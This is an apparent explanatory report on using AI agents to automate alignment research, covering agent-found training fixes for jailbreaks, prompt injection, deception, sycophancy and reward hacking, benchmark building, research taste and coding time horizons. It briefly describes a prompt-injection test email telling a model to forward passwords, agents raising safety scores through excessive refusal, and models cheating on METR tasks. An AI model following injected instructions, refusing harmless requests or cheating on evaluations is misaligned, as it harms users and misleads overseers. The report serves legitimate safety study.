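This rule is lenient because each test had only 200 or 300 questions. Chen and colleagues calculate that a drop of up to roughly 11 to 13 percentage points could escape rejection. Instruction-following got worse under all ten of the reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of the projects, and school mathematics scores fell by ten points in the reward hacking project. Each drop was small enough to be chance by itself, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the loss of capability shows up in instruction-following. They first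 wrote that the methods preserved general capability, but in their revised paper they claim only that the methods "largely" preserve it.

A developer would therefore need to do more work before using one of these methods in a product. A larger test could detect smaller losses, but it would slow the search, because the agents had to wait for this check after every attempt. One solution would be to keep the quick check during the search and apply a stricter one to the few methods that do best.

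### Tests on new benchmarks and larger models

Every project had one more benchmark that the agents never saw, which measured the same kind of misbehaviour in new circumstances. In the prompt injection project, for example, it tested a model while the model was using software tools. In all ten projects, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the original model on the hidden benchmark.

Chen and colleagues then used these results to choose one of the leading methods in each project for further testing. They needed a measure that had played no part in the choice, so they used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI system invents a scenario and tries to provoke the misbehaviour over several turns. An AI judge rates the worst behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10. The chosen methods improved on the original models for almost every failure and conversation length.

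Methods from the middle of the leaderboard achieved most of this improvement. In the deception project, one such method lowered the model's Petri rating from 7.5 to 5.4, while the winner lowered it to 5.7, a difference within the margin of error. In the prompt injection project, a mid-ranked method lowered the rating from 8.7 to 2.5, and the winner lowered it to 2.1. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods in each project, too few to tell whether the gains really stop. They suggest that optimizing for the benchmarks may have already brought all the safety it could, or that such small models could not become much safer in half an hour of training. If the benchmarks are the limit, further rounds of search raise the score without making the model safer.

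The variety of benchmarks seems to matter a great deal. When Chen and colleagues gave a team only one prompt injection benchmark, its winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other. The researchers repeated the experiment for jailbreaks with three teams, each working on a different benchmark. Each team improved its own score, but the average change on the benchmarks it had not seen was close to zero. So an automated project depends on people having already built several good tests of the same failure. Before using a benchmark, Chen and colleagues checked by hand that it measured the intended behaviour, reading about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses.

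The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of those the agents had used to develop them. The researchers applied the same training method to each larger model, which in several cases came from a different developer, and the gains on the hidden benchmark persisted in all ten projects. This is more encouraging than the Sonnet 4 trial in the April study, but the largest of these models had only 14 billion parameters.

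In two further runs, agents worked directly on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. They tried to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once. This list differed somewhat from the earlier one and included misinformation and self-harm. Each run used twelve agents for a week, each with eight GPUs. The average Petri rating fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for the larger one. More time might not have helped, since the best method for the larger model appeared 80 hours before the end and none of the next 112 submissions beat it.

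The agents could have achieved higher safety scores by making the model less helpful. In the run on the smaller model, the best accepted submission had an overall score of 22. Another scored 48, but a rule against excessive refusal excluded it because the model had begun to refuse more harmless requests. Excessive refusal was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections in that run. If nobody had thought of that rule in advance, the search would have selected a higher-scoring but less helpful model.

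### The comparison with 28 researchers

For seven of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues collected 30 proposals from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety research. Each person had up to eight hours per proposal. The study team turned the proposals into code and used them to train the same small models. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal for all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it. Their best method closed 67% of the gap for jailbreaks and 26% for sycophancy, compared with 10% and 12% for the best human proposal. Agents that started from one of the human proposals did about as well as those that chose their own direction.

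The people, however, had to submit their proposals untested, while the agents saw a score after every attempt. The geometric mean made a single attempt especially risky, because neglecting one benchmark could reduce the whole score to zero. For three of the seven failures, no human proposal both passed the capability check and scored above zero. A researcher who could run even one experiment might have noticed the problem and fixed it. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy measurements is usually partly due to luck.

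In the deception project, the size of the agents' advantage depends on which human proposals they are compared with. According to Anthropic, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the average human proposal closed 20%. But the agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human proposal. Both used much the same basic idea, which was to train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it would to a neutral question. The agents had the opportunity to refine this idea, and their version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement, to teach the model to correct errors without contradicting everything.

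Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison either. They think it supports dividing the work so that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

Agents cost much less than researchers per hour, but the difference per project is smaller. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers received $150 an hour. At these rates, five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960, and one person working for eight hours costs $1,200. The $4 does not include the graphics chips, which help to explain why the agents in the April study cost $22 an hour. At $150 an hour, the 112 hours that the two researchers may have spent in that study would have cost about $17,000, almost as much as the agents' entire run, which produced a much better result.

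### Claude Sonnet 5 trains an early version of Claude Opus 4.8

In these experiments, the agents were far more capable than the models they trained, but the plan to hand alignment research to AI will eventually require an AI system that can help align a more capable successor. Chen and colleagues made a first attempt at this with Claude Sonnet 5 as the researcher. Its task was to correct ten alignment failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some initial training on alignment-related examples but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

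The agent could create training data but could not change the training procedure. It had to address all ten failures together. The rules excluded any solution that made one of them significantly worse, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more likely to recognise that it was being tested. The agent tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through the full alignment training, closed 72%.

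Seven points is a small difference, but the comparison favours the agent. Sonnet 5 picked its data by their effect on the Petri audit, and the 65% is its best result on that same audit. Anthropic's normal training also has to deal with problems the audit did not cover, such as political bias. Anthropic describes the agent's solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own production procedure, but this compares a dataset for ten failures with training that has a much broader purpose. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

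The agent was also only slightly weaker than the model it trained. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158. The trial therefore shows that a model can do useful alignment work on a slightly more capable one, but not what would happen if the gap were much wider, as it would be between people and a far more intelligent AI. The agent also made almost one attempt an hour, and it couldn't keep up that pace if it were studying failures that take days to appear. This is why Chen and colleagues worry that feedback on alignment will become slower.

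## Choosing the question, the measure and the method

Ideation means deciding what question to ask, how to measure success and which method to try. In Anthropic's two studies, people chose the question and the measure and left the method to agents.

Many agents can try different methods at the same time, but they can't start optimizing until somebody has chosen the question and the measure. Those two decisions must therefore come first, and a poor choice wastes the work of every agent that follows. There is also less evidence on delegating them than on delegating the choice of method. Anthropic's researchers compared dozens of runs to find out who should suggest the methods. An experiment at Meta varied how much people helped an agent build a measure, but in only a few runs. Studies of how AI systems choose questions mostly compare their choices with people's choices or with what other AI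 systems rate as valuable.

### Who should suggest the methods

Wen and colleagues tested whether agents need to be steered in different directions. They set two teams of nine agents to work on weak-to-strong supervision. Each agent in one team received its own vague suggestion of where to start, while the other team received no suggestions. The directed team's PGR rose much faster and ended higher. With one team per condition, some of the difference could be luck, but another plausible cause is that the undirected agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from labels it has produced itself.

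More detailed guidance did not work better. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the agents made much slower progress. Many of the ideas were again variations on self-training, and extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced this skew but did not remove it. Others sounded principled but failed in practice. Agents that choose as they go can drop such an idea after the first bad results, but agents given a fixed list are committed to it. The researchers saw this in development runs and did not test it at full scale.

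The ideas in that pool came from a model, but Chen and colleagues tested ideas from people. They started 30 runs from one proposal each, using the 30 proposals from their comparison with human researchers, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups worked on the same seven alignment failures. Agents with a proposal had to implement it faithfully before improving it, and could switch to something else only after giving it a fair try. Both groups reached similar scores.

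Giving each agent a different human idea did not help either. For jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues ran seven teams without a human idea, seven whose five agents all started from the same idea, and seven whose agents each started from a different one. The unguided teams finished slightly ahead, but the difference was within the margin of error.

This seems to contradict the April result, in which different starting points helped. The difference may be that Chen and colleagues gave every team a survey of the literature, so even the unguided agents had a range of approaches to choose from. When the agents had no internet access, those with the survey closed 29% of the gap for sycophancy and those without it closed 21%, although each figure comes from a single run. Another possible explanation is that the researchers' proposals were fully worked out, whereas the directions in April were vague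 enough for agents to adapt. Chen and colleagues also point out that the literature is full of human ideas, so their experiment shows only that a person did not need to choose the starting point, not that human ideas are useless.

Restricting the agents had a larger effect than advising them. In another experiment on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues allowed only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The agents could create any examples they liked, but their best method closed only 4.5% of the gap, compared with 26.4% when they could use any kind of training. Allowing one more technique, which trains the model to match the probabilities that a frozen copy of itself assigns to possible answers, raised the result to 18.7%. These results also come from single runs, but the differences are large. A researcher who allows only a familiar kind of training may rule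 out the best methods.

### Why many agents have few ideas

To measure how varied the agents' ideas were, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort them into eleven families, such as self-training, data filtering and combining several models. They then calculated the Shannon entropy, where pᵢ is the share of the ideas that belong to family i:

*H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ*

The entropy is 0 bits if all the ideas belong to one family, 1 bit if they are split equally between two, and 3 bits if they are split equally among eight. It soon collapsed in the undirected team, but the different starting points largely prevented this in the directed team.

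In Chen and colleagues' jailbreak experiment, different starting points only delayed the collapse in the variety of the teams' methods. Teams given five different human ideas began with an entropy of 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams given one shared idea, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the run, all the teams were at about 0.4 bits, which is the entropy when 92% of the methods belong to one family and 8% to another.

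The agents tended to settle on whatever approach was most common in the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, the group of techniques that includes direct preference optimization. But in the projects on jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, they switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimization once it scored better.

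Agents should concentrate on an approach that works, so convergence is not always a problem. Across the ten projects, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how broadly agents explored and how well they scored. The agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the exploratory phase is the productive one. But the easiest improvements also come first, so the same pattern could appear even if diversity made no difference.

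They also tried to force agents to be original. In two additional runs, an AI judge searched the web for similar work and rejected any method that scored 60 or less out of 100 for surprise. With this filter, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The researchers' own ideas scored 36 and 41, so they were no more original than the unfiltered agents' winning methods.

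The filter did not lower the benchmark scores, and for sycophancy it raised them. In the Petri audits, though, the novel method for sycophancy was less safe than the ordinary one and barely better than no training, while the novel method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one. A novelty filter can therefore lead agents to methods they would otherwise miss, but somebody has to check these methods on a test that the agents did not optimize for.

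Earlier language models, which could not yet run experiments, also repeated themselves. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that Stanford researchers generated 4,000 research ideas with a language model and found only about 200 unique ones. Selecting the good ideas was difficult too, because human reviewers in that study agreed with each other only 56% of the time.

### What happened when experts carried out the ideas

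In that earlier study, experts had rated the model's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether the ideas also led to better research. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea about language models, without revealing its origin. People had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet the other 24. The participants spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their idea and writing a short paper on it. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

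| Score from 1 to 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores, but with only 43 ideas, that difference was not statistically significant. The study is therefore good evidence that experts had overrated the AI ideas, and weaker evidence that the human ideas were better. It also casts doubt on rating ideas before trying them. The scores before and after were only weakly correlated in most cases, and the AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to produce somewhat less exciting papers.

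Since then, models have improved a lot and trying an idea has become much cheaper. Si and colleagues paid about $2,700 per idea, at $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, seven new papers on language processing and asked them to propose small follow-up experiments, which other agents then carried out. When a model worked alone, five experiments cost about $15, including the proposals. These projects were much smaller, with at most 45 minutes on one GPU, but many ideas fail in ways that a small experiment can reveal.

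Three AI auditors judged 194 of the 415 proposed experiments to be sound, valuable and new. Kanke did not include human proposals, so we can't tell from this result whether the gap Si and colleagues found has closed. The gap matters less when agents can test their own ideas. In Anthropic's August study, testing a plausible idea that didn't work took about half an hour of training instead of a hundred hours of a researcher's time.

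### How an agent builds a benchmark

Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to shift from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations on which agents can reliably improve their scores without overfitting. Chen and colleagues add that agents have no score to improve if a failure is so new or rare that nobody has built a benchmark for it. They suggest developing a system that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test.

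Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, studied how well an agent can build a benchmark today. Their system, AutoBenchmark, comes from Meta, and the benchmarks in their experiments measure research ability, not safety. The agent works in rounds:

1. It decides what ability to measure, compares at least three designs, collects sources and writes ten tasks. Each task comes with instructions, grading criteria and a reference solution.
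2. The system runs the reference solution to make sure that the task is solvable. If the solution earns less than 90% of the possible score, the agent has to repair the task.
3. Two models attempt the tasks. One is Muse Spark 1.1, which also built the benchmark, and the other is a weaker model.
4. Five AI judges check whether the benchmark measures what it is supposed to, whether it is correct, whether a better agent could solve it, whether progress on it would be useful, and whether it is good enough overall.
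5. The next round starts from the hardest version so far that passed all five checks.

The judges are necessary because a low score can mean either that a task is difficult or that it is broken. An agent that only tried to make the solvers fail could write impossible tasks. The judges also caught mistakes that made tasks too easy, such as answers left in files the solvers could read. In one case, the agent cited a textbook chapter but had saved only a university's home page.

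Each round depends on the one before, so adding agents would not finish a benchmark sooner.

### What people added to the benchmarks

Li and colleagues compared four levels of human direction. At the lowest level, the agent received only general rules and chose the subject itself. At the next, a person stated in one sentence what the benchmark should target. At the third, a person wrote a detailed brief and selected the sources. At the highest, the person also inspected the results between rounds and advised the agent on what to do next.

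They tested the first three levels with two subjects. Rebuttal Bench is about whether a paper's authors have really answered a reviewer's criticism. Graveyard Bench is supposed to test whether an AI avoids proposing ideas that earlier research has already refuted. Claude Opus 5, which had no part in building the benchmarks, attempted the best version of each. A lower score means a harder benchmark.

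| Benchmark | Human direction | Score of Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the agent | None | 98.0 |
| Rebuttal Bench | One sentence | 83.1 |
| Rebuttal Bench | Detailed brief and sources | 65.9 |
| Graveyard Bench | One sentence | 90.7 |
| Graveyard Bench | Detailed brief and sources | 84.4 |

A score of 98.0 leaves almost no room to measure improvement. But the agent had chosen a different subject for that benchmark, so the lower scores on Rebuttal Bench may partly reflect the subject. The comparison between one sentence of direction and a detailed brief is more reliable because the subject stays the same. Only the brief made a large difference for another outside model, from Nvidia, which scored 80 on the agent's own benchmark, 81 on Rebuttal Bench with one sentence of direction, and 39 with a detailed brief. Since the brief came with selected sources, the experiment can't show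 which of the two helped more.

Li and colleagues tested advice between rounds on SilentTrain Bench, in which an AI must repair bugs that make a model train badly without an error message. The agent started with a detailed brief, but after five rounds Muse Spark still scored above 92. The researchers then split the run into two copies. The agent continued alone in one, while in the other a person told it to give the solver a job lasting several hours, to use complete files instead of excerpts, and to grade a repair by how the program behaved.

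Muse Spark scored 88.1 on the best version that the agent built alone and 64.2 on the best version it built with advice. For the Nvidia model, the scores were 83.8 and 48.8. The advice changed how the benchmark took its measurement, but not what it measured. Working alone, the agent had a clear goal and good sources, but it did not find a way to make the tasks realistic enough to be difficult.

These results come from very few runs, with one attempt per solver at each of ten tasks. Muse Spark 1.1 built all the benchmarks and also served as grader and as all five judges, so the judges may have shared the builder's blind spots. One published task from Graveyard Bench suggests that they did. It concerns locked boxes for storing pesticides, which a large trial found did not prevent self-poisoning. The solver is given the trial and must say whether it refutes the idea, which tests reading comprehension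 more than the ability to avoid dead ends. Testing that ability would mean having the solver propose new ideas and checking whether this one appears among them.

A stronger agent might also need less help. In Kanke's study, an average of at most one in five experiments proposed by the later Muse Spark 1.3 was sound, valuable and new, compared with about three in five for the larger Claude and GPT models. Li and colleagues expect the need for direction to change as models improve. Their experiment shows that a detailed brief helped one agent a great deal, but other agents may not need one.

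### Which questions agents choose

Laboratories have been slow to let AI agents choose research questions. Kanke cites a risk assessment covering February and March 2026, in which METR found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

Kanke's experiment gives an idea of what agents would choose. The models received a paper and its code but no suggested question. About two thirds of the experiments they proposed built on the paper, a quarter checked one of its claims, and only 5% opened a new direction. Of the 194 experiments that the auditors considered sound, valuable and new, 73 also went beyond the paper in a way that few researchers would think of. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed most of these 73, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed closer to the paper.

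Different models often proposed the same idea. For one paper on a faster way to generate text, the four larger models each worked once alone and once as a team. All eight lists of experiments began with the same check of the paper's correctness argument.

The models were less good at choosing among their own proposals. Each ranked its five experiments before anyone ran them. The auditors valued the model's top-ranked experiment most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment that the model had written down first worked about as well. The models tended to begin with obvious experiments and then rank their proposals in roughly the order they had written them. All of Kanke's judges were AI systems, so the study can't show whether people would have chosen better.

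In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with people. They gave agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals and checked how closely these matched the papers researchers published in 2026. On average, the proposals matched the human papers only 18% as well as those papers matched each other. The proposals matched the papers' problems and motivations far more often than their methods and research plans. Using up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap.

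An idea that nobody published in 2026 may still be good. Zhong and colleagues tested this by having experts review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The experts rated the proposals that matched no human paper lowest, which suggests that the agents had not simply found good ideas that people overlooked. The strongest agents may do better, since the tested models included inexpensive ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

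These findings complicate the idea that people should choose the direction because agents cannot. Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents find the problems a field works on more easily than they turn them into a concrete approach. In Anthropic's studies, agents developed good approaches because they could test them. But recognising a problem that many people already work on is easier than noticing one the field has neglected, and matching published papers does not test the latter.

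### The dispute over research taste

Research taste is skill at choosing worthwhile questions and experiments. Jan Leike said in 2023 that automating such choices was the special task for alignment. Wen and colleagues are less sure that agents need this skill, and write that if taste means only picking directions that turn out well, "it's debatable whether we need taste or just diversity". In weak-to-strong supervision, for example, an elegant statistical model of the teacher's errors may do worse than simple self-training, but an agent that tries both doesn't have to know in advance which is better.

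Whether this works depends on how many different methods the agents can try. If each of n independent methods has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 2%, that chance is 95% with 150 methods but 18% with ten. Reaching 95% with ten would require choosing methods that each have a 26% chance of success. Taste in choosing methods therefore matters most when few trials are possible, as when a failure appears only after a model has worked for days. It also matters whether the agents converge on similar ideas. If 150 attempts are variations on ten ideas that succeed or fail together, the chance falls back to 18%.

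Chen and colleagues' results support part of this argument. Experienced researchers presumably had more taste than the agents, but their ideas did not improve the runs. Greater diversity did not clearly improve the runs either. The agents seem to have benefited mainly from frequent scores, which they used to decide which ideas to keep.

That explanation does not cover choosing a question or a measure, because no score measures whether it is itself worth raising. Li and colleagues call deciding which problems are meaningful "a judgment we do not yet know how to delegate". In safety research, agents may favour studying failures with good benchmarks over those that matter more but are hard to measure.

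Other researchers treat taste as something that AI systems can learn. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) proposes adding a separate model to a research agent to choose which candidates to test when there isn't enough computing time to test them all. In this proposal, somebody has already set the goal, so the model could replace taste in choosing methods but not in choosing questions.

Current models are not reliable judges of safety research. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced safety researchers compare pairs of research proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs that the researchers felt strongly about. People agree with each other an estimated 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' preference in 60% of cases. Guessing would give 50%, and with 92 pairs the margin of error is about ten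 points, so the model did little better than chance. A reader of the forum version of *TASTE* objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion.

A model that disagrees with people about research directions may have different taste rather than no taste. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) gave eight models the context of a piece of research and asked them to choose between directions for future work. Sometimes a model's choice changed with the order of the options, which suggests that it had no real preference. In other cases, models consistently preferred a direction that the human authors had not recommended. Only carrying out both directions could show whose preference was better, and Si and colleagues' results are a reason not to trust ratings made before the work is done.

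The two sides are therefore partly arguing about different decisions. Trying diverse methods can replace much of the taste needed to choose one, if trials take few resources and the score is trustworthy. Nobody has shown that diversity can also replace the taste needed to choose which safety problem to work on, where a wrong choice may go unnoticed for years.

### Setting agents a safety problem

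A laboratory with little researcher time should spend more of it on the question and the measure than on suggesting methods. In Chen and colleagues' study, researchers spent up to eight hours on each proposal, and the agents did just as well without the proposals. In Li and colleagues' study, a detailed brief made the resulting benchmark much harder. The brief should name the failure, explain why it matters, list the sources to use and describe a realistic test. The researchers also need several different tests of the failure.

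The laboratory can begin the search for methods with a short survey of the literature and give each agent a different vague direction, which the agent should be free to abandon. This takes little effort and may keep the agents from crowding around the same methods early on. The rules should forbid anything that would make the result meaningless, such as training on the test data, but otherwise leave the choice of training technique open. If the agents still converge, the laboratory can put one or two under a novelty filter or use models from different developers, which Kanke found tend to propose different kinds of experiments.

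When agents propose the questions, people should read the whole list, because models often begin with the most obvious experiment. If small trials take little time and compute, testing five proposals may be faster than debating which is best. People can then use the results to decide which question deserves a larger study.

It also helps to agree in advance on when a person will step in. On SilentTrain Bench, five rounds with little progress were enough to show that the agent needed advice, and three instructions helped it make progress again. If a person had checked only at the end, the agent would have used all ten rounds and the benchmark would still have been too easy.

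## Writing and debugging research code

Once a team has chosen a question, a measure and a method to try, someone has to turn them into working code. In a safety project, this usually includes building a test environment, which combines a situation where a model could misbehave with a program that records whether it does. An environment for testing prompt injection might consist of a simulated inbox, an email with a hidden instruction to forward the user's passwords, and a script that checks whether the model sent them.

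The team may also have to change the script that trains the model. MDL Curriculum, one of the methods from Anthropic's April study, needs only a few extra lines. Other projects require code that records or alters the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. For example, researchers who have found a pattern of activations that accompanies false statements can remove it and see whether the model still makes false statements.

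Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. These figures cover all the company's code, not just safety research.

### Why coding was the easiest stage to automate

When a program crashes, the error message usually points to the faulty line. Many tests take seconds, so an agent can try a dozen repairs much faster than a person could. Agents can also work in parallel if they agree on the format of the data. For example, one can build a simulated inbox while another writes the scoring script and a third changes the training code.

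Quick automatic checks also help developers train the models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays the explanation that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because a program can check the solutions. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is poorly defined. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

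Debugging is harder to divide than writing new code, because fixing one bug can reveal another that the first had masked. Several agents can test different guesses about why a training run crashes, but they can't find a bug in the run's last step until the run gets that far.

Agents are also much better at some engineering tasks than others. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. The estimated rates are 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a trained model for its users. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

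People therefore still step in often. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention. The Rundown AI points out that the success charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to build, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to build it.

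Coding agents can also be expensive. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of them a day. That would pay 19 people for eight hours at the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid the researchers in its August study.

### How long a task an agent can complete

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks, runs the agent six times on each, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

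*probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)*

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. If h is 40 hours and k is 1 (chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple), the agent succeeds at 80% of 10-hour tasks and a third of 80-hour tasks.

METR's time horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also requires a task to be one coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task. The horizon is therefore a useful guide to work that a team can't simply split among more agents.

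By mid-2026, METR had too few long tasks to measure the most capable models well. It warned that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable, and according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of METR's 228 tasks took people that long. Cheating by models made measurement even harder. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours if it counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

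In November, METR published new measurements with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year.

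The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 40 hours might be as short as 17 or as long as 92. The same proportional increase in the horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

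A week-long horizon seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's agents completing only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's measure are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. But the measurements cover different work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and the people who set the human times were new to the tasks. A company's researchers know their codebase well and may give an agent a task that depends on unwritten knowledge.

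A safety team can expect results closer to METR's when an agent writes a small experiment from scratch, and closer to OpenAI's when it has to modify a large training system.

### Why developer trials became hard to run

METR ran a randomized trial in early 2025 to measure how much time AI saves programmers, which a time horizon doesn't show. Open-source developers worked on some tasks with AI and others without it. They thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa attributes the slowdown partly to inexperience with the tools.

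METR's follow-up found that developers were 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) treats this result as roughly a lower bound. METR considers it too low because some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the trial, when they expected AI to speed up the work. If AI makes four of a developer's ten equally long tasks three times as fast and the other six 1.1 times as fast, the true speed-up is 1.47. But if the developer keeps the four tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, METR measures 1.1.

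METR's *Progress Report* (2026) notes a further difficulty in measuring time, since many developers now run several agents at once. If someone supervises four tasks for two hours, each task takes two hours from start to finish but only an average of half an hour of the person's time. The trial's timing method was designed for people who work on one task at a time.

METR (2026) tried a cheaper method on 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by seven of its technical staff. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and METR compared this with the time the person had spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. Such estimates are better read as upper bounds because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently, as Epoch AI notes about a similar analysis.

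In a spring 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them four times as fast, but the 2025 trial showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa avoids both stopwatches and self-reports by starting from the eightfold rise in merged code per person at Anthropic. In the simplest version of the argument, research output depends on code and on all other work in this way:

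*research output = codeᵝ × other work¹⁻ᵝ*

The exponent β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of the values people said were reasonable when asked. If the amount of code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^½, or about 2.83.

This version assumes an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1. Nobody knows the true value, but Kwa shows that it hardly matters. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers with fast agents will spend less time coding, so only extremely fast agents could explain an eightfold increase. If code is a good substitute, they will spend more time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough.

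| σ | Coding speed-up needed | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift is this stable partly by coincidence. The effect of σ nearly cancels out when the increase in code is close to e², about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure is 8.

The result is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa keeps at one half despite substantial uncertainty. If researchers used to spend only 30% of their time coding, the same formula gives an uplift of 1.87. Kwa also assumes at first that all code is equally valuable. If AI speeds up routine code more than critical code, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. A rough correction for wordiness lowers it to between 1.84 and 2.08.

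Kwa doubts that wordier AI code explains much of the increase. Code per person had reached 2.5 times its old level by late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and then rose to 5.8 and 8 times within two quarters. Newer models did not seem much wordier than older ones. Another assumption is that researchers divide their time in the way that most helps research, though some may write more code because agents have made it fun.

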